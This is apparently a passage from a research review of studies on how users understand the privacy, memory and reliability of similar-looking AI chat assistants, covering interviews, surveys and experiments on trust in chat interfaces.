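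There are other explanations, though, and the study cannot rule them out. Google is well known for making its money from advertising, and several participants mentioned this. The two bookings also worked differently. ChatGPT could not complete a booking from its own window at that time and sent people to Expedia for the last step, whereas Gemini seemed to take the whole booking in the chat. One woman's main worry about Gemini was giving it her credit card number. Six participants thought that ChatGPT did not need a privacy notice, since it had not asked them for sensitive information. If Gemini did ask them for more, then some of the extra worry was reasonable and tells us nothing about mistaken pictures. (The researchers note that both assistants would ask for card details when prompted to book.)

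The drawings can be read in more than one way. "ChatGPT" is a much more famous name than "OpenAI", so a participant who wrote "ChatGPT" in a box may have meant the product and its owner together, as others did with Gemini and Google. If so, they would have had the representation picture of ChatGPT but not the vocabulary for it.

The set-up was also artificial, because participants used a shared account and invented personal details, so their own information was never at risk. They stopped just before submitting the booking, and the researchers then showed them a screenshot of a successful booking in Gemini. Both assistants sometimes behaved unpredictably. Expedia was the only outside company, and a plug-in from an unknown firm might have worried people more. Since the interviews, both providers have stopped asking for payment details in their windows.

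Even so, the study fits poorly with the claim that similar windows produce similar judgements. The same people used two chat windows within an hour and judged them very differently, but their judgements were not well founded and apparently rested on brand names, a logo and what each assistant asked for.

The students in London may have responded differently because of the method. Seymour and colleagues gave people one assistant and listened for remarks about companies. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave people two and asked them to draw everyone involved. People can probably tell companies apart when asked, but ordinary use of an assistant rarely prompts them to.

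### Rules borrowed from the consulting room

Some people have a clear idea of the rules on their data, but the rules they have in mind apply in another setting. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 adults in the United States in August and September 2024. All used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ChatGPT, for mental-health support at least once a month. The researchers left the word "privacy" out of their advertisements to avoid attracting people unusually concerned about it.

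Seven of the 21 participants thought that health-privacy rules such as HIPAA, the main US law on medical information, protected their conversations. HIPAA binds certain healthcare providers and the businesses that work for them, and most chatbot services are neither. One woman had signed confidentiality papers with each of her therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms, which she had clicked to accept, contained something similar. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have the relevant laws and procedures. Another inferred confidentiality partly from competence, expecting protection because he thought Gemini was intelligent enough to recognise his information as sensitive.

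Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how the company might store or use what they said. One thought everything went "into a big database". Thirteen had never read a privacy policy, and five had tried to.

Thirteen of the 21 interviewees worried that their chats might reach employers, insurers or other outsiders, and ten took some precaution. One woman asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old character in a book. That keeps her name out of the story, though the company could still connect the story to her account. The other eleven took no precautions, and five of them thought precautions were pointless. None of the interviewees wanted to stop using their chatbot.

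Kwesi and colleagues conclude that participants confused human-like empathy with human-like accountability. The interviews fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the study didn't include a less empathetic chatbot for comparison. Participants also described their own behaviour, and the study had no chat logs to check their accounts against.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support at least once a week. Everyone gave an interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview.

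Most participants started with practical tasks, such as work or school assignments, and gradually moved to personal matters. They ended up sharing diagnoses, accounts of trauma and details of their finances, often while using the assistant for something else. Someone who asks a colleague about a spreadsheet and then talks to a therapist about a trauma moves to a different room and usually signs a form. These users stayed in the same window for both kinds of conversation with one assistant, so nothing prompted them to ask whether the rules fit the new subject.

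Participants felt that the assistant was private, partly because it did not judge them. Vecchione and colleagues call this privacy illusory, since HIPAA does not cover the chats and courts can order companies to hand them over. But participants who knew more about data practices did not reliably worry more or take more care. One participant reasoned that they might as well get something out of the chats if the companies were going to use the data anyway. Correcting mistaken beliefs about privacy may therefore have less effect than one would hope, at least on people who have nowhere else to go for support.

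Several participants deliberately chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's stated privacy protections at the time, and one used Claude for almost everything to do with mental health. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had found a similar case in 2023, a man who preferred ChatGPT to Bing Chat after certain conversations with Bing seemed to lead to targeted marketing. So people can distinguish between providers with similar interfaces when they have another source of information, such as a company's promises, its reputation or a suspicious advert.

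One man also noticed a change behind a single window. He had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT, and when OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o, he said the company had "lobotomized" her. He tried to recreate her with another provider and got what he called a copy of a copy. His case shows that a devoted user can detect a change of model, but he noticed a change in her manner, and a model can become less accurate while keeping the same tone.

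The researchers say they began with the view that existing rules on AI are inadequate for emotional uses. Their participants were volunteers and may think harder about chatbots than most users do, especially the eight who kept diaries about them.

### What the assistant remembers

Memory is a good test of mental models because it is easy to describe and hard to see. It also differs between products and settings. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users about it, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, with ChatGPT as the main example. ("RAG-based" means that the assistant finds the stored details by retrieval.)

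Some participants thought the assistant's memory ended with each chat, so a new window started with none. Others believed the assistant remembered them because the provider trained the model on their conversations. A third group thought the assistant processed the conversation, for example by writing a summary or saving selected points separately, which is closest to how ChatGPT's feature works. The rest said they did not know. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

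The first two beliefs may lead to opposite mistakes. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat may say too much, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues warn of a false sense of security. Someone who thinks every chat goes into the model may hold back details that would have improved the answer. One participant feared the company was using the data for training "from the very beginning". The study did not measure how much people in either group disclosed, so both effects are plausible guesses.

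The belief that an assistant's memory ends with the chat is roughly true of how it answers in a new chat, if it has no memory feature or the feature is switched off. The participants had used many such products, and several had used Kimi, a Chinese assistant, alongside ChatGPT. But the belief confuses what the assistant remembers with what the company stores, and a company can keep every transcript even if its assistant starts afresh each time. Users can test the assistant's memory by opening a new chat and asking what it knows about them, but no test in the chat window will show whether the company has kept their transcripts.

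For the earlier study *Ghost of the past*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 Chinese participants with an average age of 22.6, nearly all of whom had used ChatGPT. Five showed an understanding of long-term memory, and thirty had not noticed the messages that appear when the assistant adds something to its memory. Even some frequent users thought that memory stayed within one conversation, or that the assistant might share it with other users. Long-term memory was still a new feature, so users probably understand it somewhat better now.

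People also draw wrong conclusions from accurate observations. In the 2023 interviews by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, one woman noticed that ChatGPT's answers improved as a conversation went on. She concluded that her messages were training a personal model, but a more likely cause was that ChatGPT could read the earlier part of the chat. Another woman hesitated to share her account because she thought other people's messages would spoil the training.

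Fourteen of the 19 people in the same interviews did not know that they could stop OpenAI from using their chats for training. One man who paid for ChatGPT was surprised to learn that OpenAI used his chats for training by default. He thought his subscription should have prevented it, and nothing in the chat window indicated otherwise.

### How far a few dozen people can take the argument

*Digital Companionship* (2025) interviewed 15 users of ChatGPT and 15 users of the companion app Replika. According to the paper, 10 to 20 people per group is typical in this kind of research. The aim is to collect detailed accounts, and the researchers do not claim that the participants represent all users.

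Interviewers usually stop when new participants no longer bring up new themes, a point called saturation. Kwesi and colleagues reached it after 17 interviews and did four more to make sure. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), a study of 21 users, also added four interviews that turned up nothing new. Saturation suggests that the list of beliefs is nearly complete, at least for people like the participants, but it doesn't show how many users hold each belief.

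If one user in ten holds a certain mistaken belief and researchers interview 21 users at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is about 89%, so the interviews will probably uncover it. If one user in 50 holds it, the chance drops to about 35%. Interviews could therefore easily miss a rare mistaken belief, even one that does great harm to the people who hold it.

Estimating how common a belief is takes far more people than an interview study usually includes. Seven of Kwesi and colleagues' 21 participants (33%) thought that health-privacy rules protected them. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, the true share among similar users could plausibly have been anywhere from 17% to 55%. Because they were not, the uncertainty is wider by an amount that nobody can calculate.

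Recruitment biases the results in different ways. The empathy study advertised its subject and accepted only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot, so it could not measure how many people feel none. The students in London were young and used to academic references, which may be why they trusted links so much. One person who qualified for Zhang, Yao and colleagues' study declined because they worried about sharing sensitive data. Privacy studies will tend to miss the people most concerned about privacy, so they may make users in general look more careless than they are.

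An interview can also create the belief it records. People asked to draw what happens inside ChatGPT will draw something, even if they have never thought about it. The woman whose drawing most resembled magic said she had never thought about it before. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a proposal for a research workshop, argues that current assistants make such beliefs harder to form and to study because the systems are opaque, adapt over time and increasingly act on their own across files and websites. A picture someone drew of Gemini in 2024 may have little to do with how they see it now.

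Interviews are better than questionnaires at revealing what people don't know. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of AI agents as partial or absent. In the accompanying survey, 73% of respondents claimed full understanding and 0.9% claimed none. The two groups were different people, so the gap may partly reflect who took part. But it is also much easier to claim full understanding on a questionnaire than in an interview, where people have to explain the system.

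None of these researchers varied how closely one assistant's window resembled another's, which is the biggest gap in this evidence on look-alike windows. Zhang, Ye and colleagues later tested a pop-up that shows users what an assistant could infer about them, but they compared it with ChatGPT's ordinary settings, not with a different assistant. The interviews recorded what people believed and sometimes why, so the cause of those beliefs has to be inferred from the reasons people gave.

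### Which mistakes a shared design could explain

Some of these mistaken beliefs would have been right about another assistant with a similar window. Users may have learned them there, and the similar design may have helped to carry them over. Examples include the belief that memory ends with the chat and the belief that ChatGPT was searching the web in 2023, as Bing Chat was. The paying customer who thought his subscription kept his chats out of training would have been right about some business accounts. In all of these cases, the systems are configured differently, but the window gives little sign of it.

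Passing the test only makes a shared design a possible cause. People who thought ChatGPT was searching could just as well have got the idea from Google, whose page of links looks nothing like a chat. The students in London took their suspicion of paid placement from search engines and social media. People evidently carry beliefs between products that look quite different if the products seem to do the same job. Seymour and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to see separate AI agents as one general intelligence, even when the evidence suggested otherwise. *Digital Companionship* similarly reports that people's views of one chatbot spilled over to AI as a whole. If people think of "AI" as a single thing, giving each assistant its own colours and layout might not lead them to see the assistants as separate.

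The belief in legal protection looks more like unfamiliarity with the law, encouraged by a sympathetic tone. Participants who explained it talked about therapists, medical information and how clever the chatbot was, and none of the reasons that Kwesi and colleagues quote mentions another chatbot. The belief would probably arise even if there were only one assistant. So would the habit of accepting a link as proof without opening it, which the London students seem to have learned from academic papers. OpenAI's absence from the hotel drawings runs against the claim, since participants pictured two similar chat windows differently.

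Mistakes caused by unfamiliarity should become less common with practice, but those caused by switching between similar assistants might get worse as a person uses more of them. These studies are too small to test this properly, but practice alone does not seem to help much. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found confusion about memory at every level of technical knowledge and experience, and in *Ghost of the past* some frequent users were as mistaken as anyone.

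## Surveys: how common the misunderstandings are

Most of the ChatGPT users Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed did not know they could keep their chats out of training. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues asked 211 people in the UK a similar question, and 71% did not know about the setting.

The 211 participants used an AI assistant at least once a month, and all but one had used ChatGPT. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and did not mention privacy in the invitation. Only 15 participants (7%) had opted out of training. If this were a random sample, the plausible range would be about 4% to 11%.

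Participants had taken an average of 1.4 of the eight precautions listed. The most common were deleting chats (31%) and removing sensitive details from a message (27%). Although 24% said they had read the privacy policy, the true share is probably lower, since an earlier UK study found that fewer than 1% of people click on such policies.

Ignorance of the setting explains only part of the low opt-out rate, since at least 46 of the 61 people who knew about it had not changed it. Training worried participants the least of ten privacy scenarios, and 74% were only slightly concerned about it or not concerned at all.

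### What people expect the buttons to do

Malki and colleagues also designed screens for a fictional, unbranded assistant modelled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and asked participants what its privacy settings would do. On opting out of training, 54% chose the correct answer, that the company would stop using their data in future but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep using their data as before. No company has a practical way to remove one person's messages from a large model without retraining it.

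They then asked when certain things would happen after someone pressed "Delete all chats".

| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lose access to my chats | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| The company permanently deletes my chats | 76% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| The model loses what it learned from them | 32% | 11% | 9% | 47% |

The answer given by the 76% in the middle row is wrong for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's standard practice is to keep deleted chats for 30 days. But the made-up assistant had no owner, and storage periods depend on the company, so a well-informed participant would have wanted to know whose assistant it was. The answers can't show whether people expect practices to vary between companies.

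The bottom row is stronger evidence that respondents were mistaken. The 9% who answered "later" may reasonably have been thinking of when a newer model replaces the current one. But the 43% who expected the model to forget within days were wrong about every major assistant.

Malki and colleagues' sample was small and unusually well educated, with about 70% holding a degree. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults and also found that many did not know how companies used their data or that they could opt out.

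### A figure of 76% that measures something else

In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) report a much higher rate of misunderstanding. According to their abstract, 76% of participants did not understand the basics of privacy risks. The study had only 41 participants, mostly male students and staff from one London university's computer science circles, recruited by convenience and word of mouth up to April 2024.

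The paper does not say how it measured "the basics". Only one result matches the 76% figure. When asked "If you do, do you take any steps to protect your privacy?", 32% described no steps when using chatbots and 44% described a limited number. If this is the source, the figure measures what people do, and it could include someone who fully understood the risks and never told a chatbot anything personal.

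Participants did much better on the knowledge questions. When Ive and colleagues asked why sharing information with a chatbot can be risky, 93% gave at least one of the two kinds of reason the researchers were looking for. According to the abstract, 27% lacked understanding of how providers handle data, but in the results 27% is the share who *mentioned* that chatbots store and use data.

Only two of the 41 participants mentioned that some chatbot providers might be more trustworthy than others, a smaller finding but one more relevant to look-alike assistants. They weren't asked about this directly, so the others may have thought it too.

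### What people would accept

Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI ethics, asked 300 US users of ChatGPT what a company may properly do with their chats. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their conversations. The researchers varied seven details at random:

- who received the conversations
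- the recipient's country
- the purpose
- which conversations they were
- whether the user had consented
- whether the chats were anonymous
- whether anyone had removed identifying details

Participants rated their agreement with "This is an appropriate use of my ChatGPT data" and said how much it would concern them.

Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings. Neither the recipient (a hospital or a big technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) had a detectable effect. This fits poorly with contextual integrity, a theory in which the recipient matters a great deal. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may object to any sharing, or may draw distinctions that the scenarios left out. It is also possible that people who read 30 nearly identical paragraphs start to skim for the words about consent.

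If users apply the same rule no matter who receives their words, they may see little reason to ask which company is behind a chat window. But every scenario was about ChatGPT, so the study doesn't show whether people hold an employer's assistant to the same standard. On average, participants disagreed that their ChatGPT conversations would stay private.

### What a model can work out

People who keep their name and address out of a chat may still reveal more than they realise, because a model can infer personal details from innocent remarks. In June and July 2025, Wang, Taft and colleagues tested how well 240 US adults could anticipate such inferences (*Beyond PII*, 2025). Each participant read four short texts, each of which gave away one of eight details, such as the writer's age, income or place of birth. For each text, they rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the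 eight.

Half the marks for each text were for spotting the detail the model could infer, and half for ruling out the seven it couldn't. Someone who suspected every detail, or none, would therefore score 50%. Participants did only a little better than chance.

The researchers then revealed the detail and asked participants to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. Most people paraphrased, the least effective method, while making the text vaguer or more general worked better. ChatGPT did better than the participants at the same task.

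The texts were artificial online comments by imaginary strangers, and people may judge their own messages better. Similar chat interfaces are also unlikely to cause these mistakes, because any capable model can make such inferences, whatever its interface.

### A poll by a company with something to sell

DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports the company's own poll of 1,944 US adults in June 2026. DuckDuckGo is a search company that markets itself on privacy, and the report promotes Duck.ai, its service for chatting anonymously with other companies' models.

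The company polled people on whether they knew six facts about how AI companies store, review and disclose chats, and 43% knew none of them. Among self-described active users, about a third knew none. Of all respondents, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that courts or law enforcement can demand people's chats.

Three of the six facts concern differences that a chat window does not show. Employers can access work accounts, free accounts often have weaker privacy protections than paid ones, and storage and deletion settings vary by provider. Because 43% of respondents knew none of the six, at most 57% knew any given one of these three.

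DuckDuckGo chose the questions and has a commercial interest in finding widespread ignorance. It used quotas for age, gender and region, but the respondents came from an online panel, and the stated margin of error of 2.2 points covers only random sampling error. However, the poll could also understate ignorance, because people find it easy to say yes when asked whether they knew a fact. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) also found some loose wording. In one place, the company wrote that 43% of parents who use AI had told a chatbot something they had never shared with another person. Elsewhere, it limited the claim to doctors, therapists, close friends, parents and children, which is the safer reading.

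Differences in who was surveyed may partly explain why DuckDuckGo's result on training seems to conflict with that of Malki and colleagues, who found that 76% of participants had already heard that companies might train on chats. Malki and colleagues recruited regular users, while DuckDuckGo's respondents included people who had never used a chatbot. People are also more likely to have heard of training than to know that it is the default.

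### Do people know which assistant they are judging?

No major survey in 2026 seems to have asked people whether they know which *model* they are using. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 US adults in March, "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" ChatGPT came first with 31%, then Gemini with 21% and Copilot with 11%. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports the share of people who have ever used each product, which was 44% for ChatGPT. Neither question measures whether users know that one of these products may use several models.

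DuckDuckGo's six facts seem to be the closest anyone has come to asking directly about the difference between personal and business accounts. Epoch AI, the research group that worked with Ipsos on its survey, wrote another questionnaire that asks which subscriptions people pay for themselves and "Does your job provide you with access to an AI chatbot?" The answers could show how many people have both kinds of account, but not whether they know that the data terms differ.

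Pollsters have asked more often about accuracy. YouGov's *US AI Brand Rankings Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI brands on it. The marketing website Agile Brand Guide gives YouGov's net ratings as 30.3 for ChatGPT, 25.3 for Gemini and 14.4 for Claude. This ranking matches the order of popularity, so the gaps may partly reflect how well known each brand is. A net rating usually means the share of people with a good opinion minus the share with a bad one, so a brand that few people know will score near zero even if its users think it is excellent.

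The gaps nearly disappear when people rate an assistant they use. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? found that between 70% and 72% of users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, the three most popular tools, trusted their tool a fair amount or a lot. For Meta AI the figure was 60%. Users may be missing differences in reliability between the top three, or the three may be about equally good. To tell which, researchers would need to have the same people rate several assistants and compare the ratings with the assistants' measured accuracy.

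Satisfaction scores are similarly close. *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) describes a March 2026 survey of 2,711 people in which the assistants scored between 71 and 76 out of 100. Gemini scored 76 among all its users and 82 among paying customers, who may have had a better model or may have paid because they already liked it.

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that those who trusted ChatGPT also tended to trust language models in general (a correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). This fits with people judging all assistants alike, but the students may have been thinking of ChatGPT when asked about "language models".

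The students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and producing citations. Their trust therefore had some of what Lee and See call functional specificity, even though every task happened in the same window. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than the others did (3.06 against 3.35 out of 5).

### Worried people who type anyway

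Of Tran and colleagues' participants, 82% called their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their finances. At least 29% of participants therefore regarded the chats as sensitive and had talked about their health in them.

Researchers call this kind of mismatch the *privacy paradox*. Here it may not be much of a paradox, because people can consider information sensitive and still choose to share it. The participants mainly objected to information being shared without their consent, which doesn't rule out asking an AI assistant about a rash.

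Some people may decide that the help is worth the risk. Others have given up, like the participant in Malki and colleagues' survey who wrote that "not using the app doesn't even protect you". Still others may leave the opt-out alone because it covers only training and they are worried about something else. In the same survey, 59% were quite or very concerned about companies using chats to predict people's finances and selling the predictions to credit agencies, while only 9% were that concerned about training.

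Surveys can also create some of the concern they measure. Only 20% of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard of the credit scenario before the survey, so many of them formed an opinion on the spot. The evidence on behaviour is mostly self-reported. Ive and colleagues did watch people type, and their participants revealed more to a chatbot than on a form asking similar questions. But the researchers had promised to store the answers locally and anonymise them, so it was reasonable for participants to share more.

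### Why surveys leave the cause open

Malki and colleagues showed everyone the same mock-up, so we can't tell from their survey how many people would have expected the model to forget if the screens had looked different. People may have picked up that expectation from deleting photos or emails.

In the survey, after allowing for age, education and other factors, the odds of having opted out of training were almost 18 times as high among people who used several assistants as among those who used one. This is weak evidence against the idea that moving between similar interfaces makes people careless. Only 15 people opted out, so the true ratio could be very different, and people who try several assistants probably already know more about technology.

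A more informative survey would ask people which assistants and account types they use, then check whether their wrong beliefs about one are true of another they use. Someone who wrongly thinks their personal account is exempt from training, but has never had a work account, must have got the idea elsewhere. Even if the belief were true of another account they use, that would not show that similar interfaces caused the mistake. Testing that requires an experiment that changes only the interface.

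## Experiments: changing the window, the sources or the assistant

Some experiments change only the interface, but nearly all of them compare a chat window with something very different, such as an encyclopedia page. Others have almost no interface, and people read about one AI system failing and then say what they expect of the next one. The claim about look-alike assistants needs support from both groups, because it depends on appearance affecting trust and on trust passing from one assistant to another.

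### The same words in a different window

In July 2023, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues showed 606 English speakers four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate (*Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, 2023). They randomly assigned 201 people to see the texts in a ChatGPT window, 195 to see them as Wikipedia pages and 210 to see plain text. Each person read the openings of two Wikipedia articles and two texts written by ChatGPT. Participants rated each text from 1 to 5 on 11 adjectives, including "accurate", "honest" and "clear".

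The window made almost no difference. The median trustworthiness score was 4.25 in all three groups, and the median competence score ranged from 4.25 to 4.33. The p-value for competence was 0.998, so chance alone would nearly always produce differences at least that large. Participants found ChatGPT's own texts slightly clearer than Wikipedia's (4.50 against 4.33), but not detectably more or less trustworthy.

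Huschens and colleagues conclude that people don't doubt ChatGPT's texts even when they know where the texts come from, and they consider this a risk. But the researchers had checked the texts and found no major mistakes, so trusting an accurate text about Canada equally in all three layouts was not an error. For the same reason, the experiment could not show whether a ChatGPT window makes people more willing to accept a mistake.

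*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people in total. The experiments presented answers to general-knowledge questions as a Wikipedia page, a screen recording of ChatGPT typing, or a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking, with identical wording in all three. Half of the answers were accurate and half contained errors. One inaccurate answer advised people who met a wolf to make loud noises so that it would not notice them.

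People generally rated accurate answers as more credible than inaccurate ones, but in both experiments the difference was smaller when Alexa read the answers out than when they appeared on the static page. The difference was also significantly smaller in the ChatGPT recordings than on the static page in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but not in the first (p = 0.212). The form's effect on people's ability to spot errors accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained.

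When Anderl and colleagues asked how trustworthy each source was in general, participants rated online encyclopedias highest. But they found individual answers more credible when a voice assistant delivered them, and in the second experiment they were worse at spotting errors in a chatbot's answers. Most surveys on trust in AI measure general opinions like these, so they may be a poor guide to what people do with a particular answer.

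The newest test, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), showed 405 people in Poland two true health texts and two false ones. One false text promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other denied that most people with high blood pressure need drugs. Each participant saw all four texts in the same format, either a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

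| Format | People | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 141 | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 146 | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Discussion forum | 118 | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no detectable difference to the ratings of true texts. False texts got higher ratings in the ChatGPT conversation than in the article, and higher still on the forum. The gap between the ratings of true and false texts was about one point for people who read the articles and about half a point for people who read the ChatGPT conversations.

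This pattern explains much of the disagreement between the two older studies. Huschens and colleagues used only accurate texts, and accurate texts got the same ratings in every format here too. Anderl and colleagues suggest another reason, that still pictures of ChatGPT hide the conversational character their recordings brought out. That may be part of it, but Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a difference with still pictures too, so the typing shown in recordings is not essential.

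The health study included only two false claims, and its layouts differed in more than conversational style. The article had a photograph, and the forum post carried a username that suggested medical expertise. The average rating for false texts in the ChatGPT window was still below the midpoint of the scale, so on average the window made people less sure that the texts were wrong but did not persuade them that the texts were right. The study also excluded 49 people, about one in nine of those who had passed the earlier checks, because they could not correctly say which format they had seen. Such people may be less affected by the window.

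Among the 146 people who saw the ChatGPT version, how often someone used chatbots was almost unrelated to how credible they found the texts (a correlation of 0.01). Experienced users did no better even on the false texts, where experience should have helped if unfamiliarity were the main problem.

### What a name or a character adds

All three studies compare a chat window with another kind of page. Their results therefore fit the claim that similar windows confuse people no better than they fit the claim that the chat format itself is the problem.

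The second experiment by Anderl and colleagues comes closer to that claim. About half of the 666 participants saw the real brands, and the others saw unbranded mock-ups of a chatbot, a voice assistant and an encyclopedia. The brand made no difference to the credibility ratings (p = 0.973), and participants rated the unbranded chatbot about as credible as ChatGPT. The brand also made no difference to how well people told accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

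We would expect this result if people trust the chat format and pay little attention to who runs the chatbot. If so, a two-person start-up could be trusted as much as a famous company by using the usual layout. However, the branded and unbranded chatbots gave identical answers, so ignoring the brand was not a mistake. Only about 108 people saw each version, too few to rule out a modest difference between the two. Nobody saw both versions, and people may pay more attention to a name when they can compare two.

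Changing an assistant's character can have a larger effect. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, received advice from chatbots with four different characters. In cases with a clear answer, they rejected correct advice 25% of the time when it came from a chatbot that presented itself as a friend, 18.2% when it came from a plain information bot, 13.3% when it came from one that presented itself as a fellow health worker, and 9.5% when it came from one that spoke for the health department.

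All of that advice was correct, so the workers should not have rejected any of it. Their reaction to the different characters was unhelpful. This weakens the case that distinctive assistants would improve judgement, since an assistant's owner can give it any character.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Other researchers keep the same window and change the reply's content. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources to check the details and treated contradictions within a reply as a sign that it was unreliable.

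The researchers then tested these clues on 308 people, who answered difficult questions with the help of an invented model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each reply gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources, and each participant saw all these kinds of reply. "Explanation" here means supporting detail, such as the steps of a calculation, which may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

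Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations raised people's trust in good and bad answers alike, while sources improved what Lee and See call the resolution of trust, meaning how closely it follows the quality of the answers. The result for sources is more encouraging than the interviews in London, where students took a link as proof and rarely opened it. The participants in the experiment had to find correct answers to hard questions, which probably made them more careful than someone looking up thyme. Even so, sources and explanations both made them more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

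All of Theta's replies came from the same assistant, yet people relied on some less than others. So users can spot a weak answer without a different-looking window if the answer itself contains clues. This counts against the claim that similar windows are a large part of the problem with reliability, though such clues don't help users judge confidentiality.

How an assistant displays its sources seems to matter less than whether it has any. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people in the United States to research a controversial question with a working chatbot and write a short essay on it. One question was whether the government should provide universal health care. Five groups used the same model, but the display of its sources differed:

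- no sources at all
- a list that opened when the user clicked a button
- a card that appeared when the user pointed at a citation
- a full list under each reply
- a sidebar with each source next to the sentence that cited it

People pointed at the sources far more often when the details were always on screen. They did so an average of 26.7 times with the list under the reply and 24.0 times with the sidebar, compared with 3.8 times with the list that opened on request and 5.2 times with the cards. Hardly anyone read the original pages. The list that opened on request led to the most clicks on sources, with an average of only 0.85 per person.

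The display had little effect on how credible, relevant or satisfying people found the assistant. He and Liu's analysis of these opinions contains 48 estimates of the effect of the display, alone or in combination with the number of citations. Four were statistically significant, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone.

The sidebar had clearer effects on what people took away from the task. People with the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the claim they were researching, although most had not opened the sources. They also reported learning less than people who had no sources, unless there were many citations. If the estimates are taken literally, this difference disappears at about 24 citations (a loss of 1.93 on the scale of the statistical model, reduced by 0.08 for each citation).

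The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether sources improved anyone's judgement. The five windows had visibly different layouts but ran the same model, and people had much the same opinion of the assistant's credibility whichever one they used. However, each person used only one layout, and a difference in layout might be more noticeable with two assistants side by side.

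### When one failure counts against the others

The claim also depends on trust transferring from one system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments, most using short written scenarios, with a total of 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news article, based on a real case, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a calculation error.

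People who had read about the algorithm expected more errors in Kentucky than those who had read about a person (an average of 5.32 against 4.84). Similar scenarios produced similar gaps in a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity (4.81 against 4.30) and among people who worked or had trained in technology (5.30 against 4.78). Each gap was about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

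Longoni and colleagues say this happens because people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, and most people see algorithms as another group. In a further experiment, 502 participants rated algorithms as much more similar to each other than human officials were (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). This difference statistically accounted for most of the transfer. Participants also took a 16-question test on AI, and those with high scores generalised from the failure as much as those with low ones.

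Next, the researchers tried to remove the effect. When they told some people that states used different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common, expectations of error in the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64. The figure for a human official in the same condition was 4.45, a difference small enough to be chance. Keeping the algorithm but having a person make the final decision also removed the extra transfer.

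The experiment with the contractors is the best evidence in this group for the claim about look-alike assistants. If people transfer a judgement from one system to another because they believe the two are alike, anything that strengthens this belief should increase the transfer, and similar windows could well strengthen it. But the participants did not see two systems. They read a statement that it would be hard to group the algorithms together, which comes close to telling them the answer and conveys much more than a different colour scheme would.

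The experiments also count against the claim because the algorithms in Arkansas and Kentucky had no windows, logos or layouts. People grouped them together based on the label "algorithm" alone.

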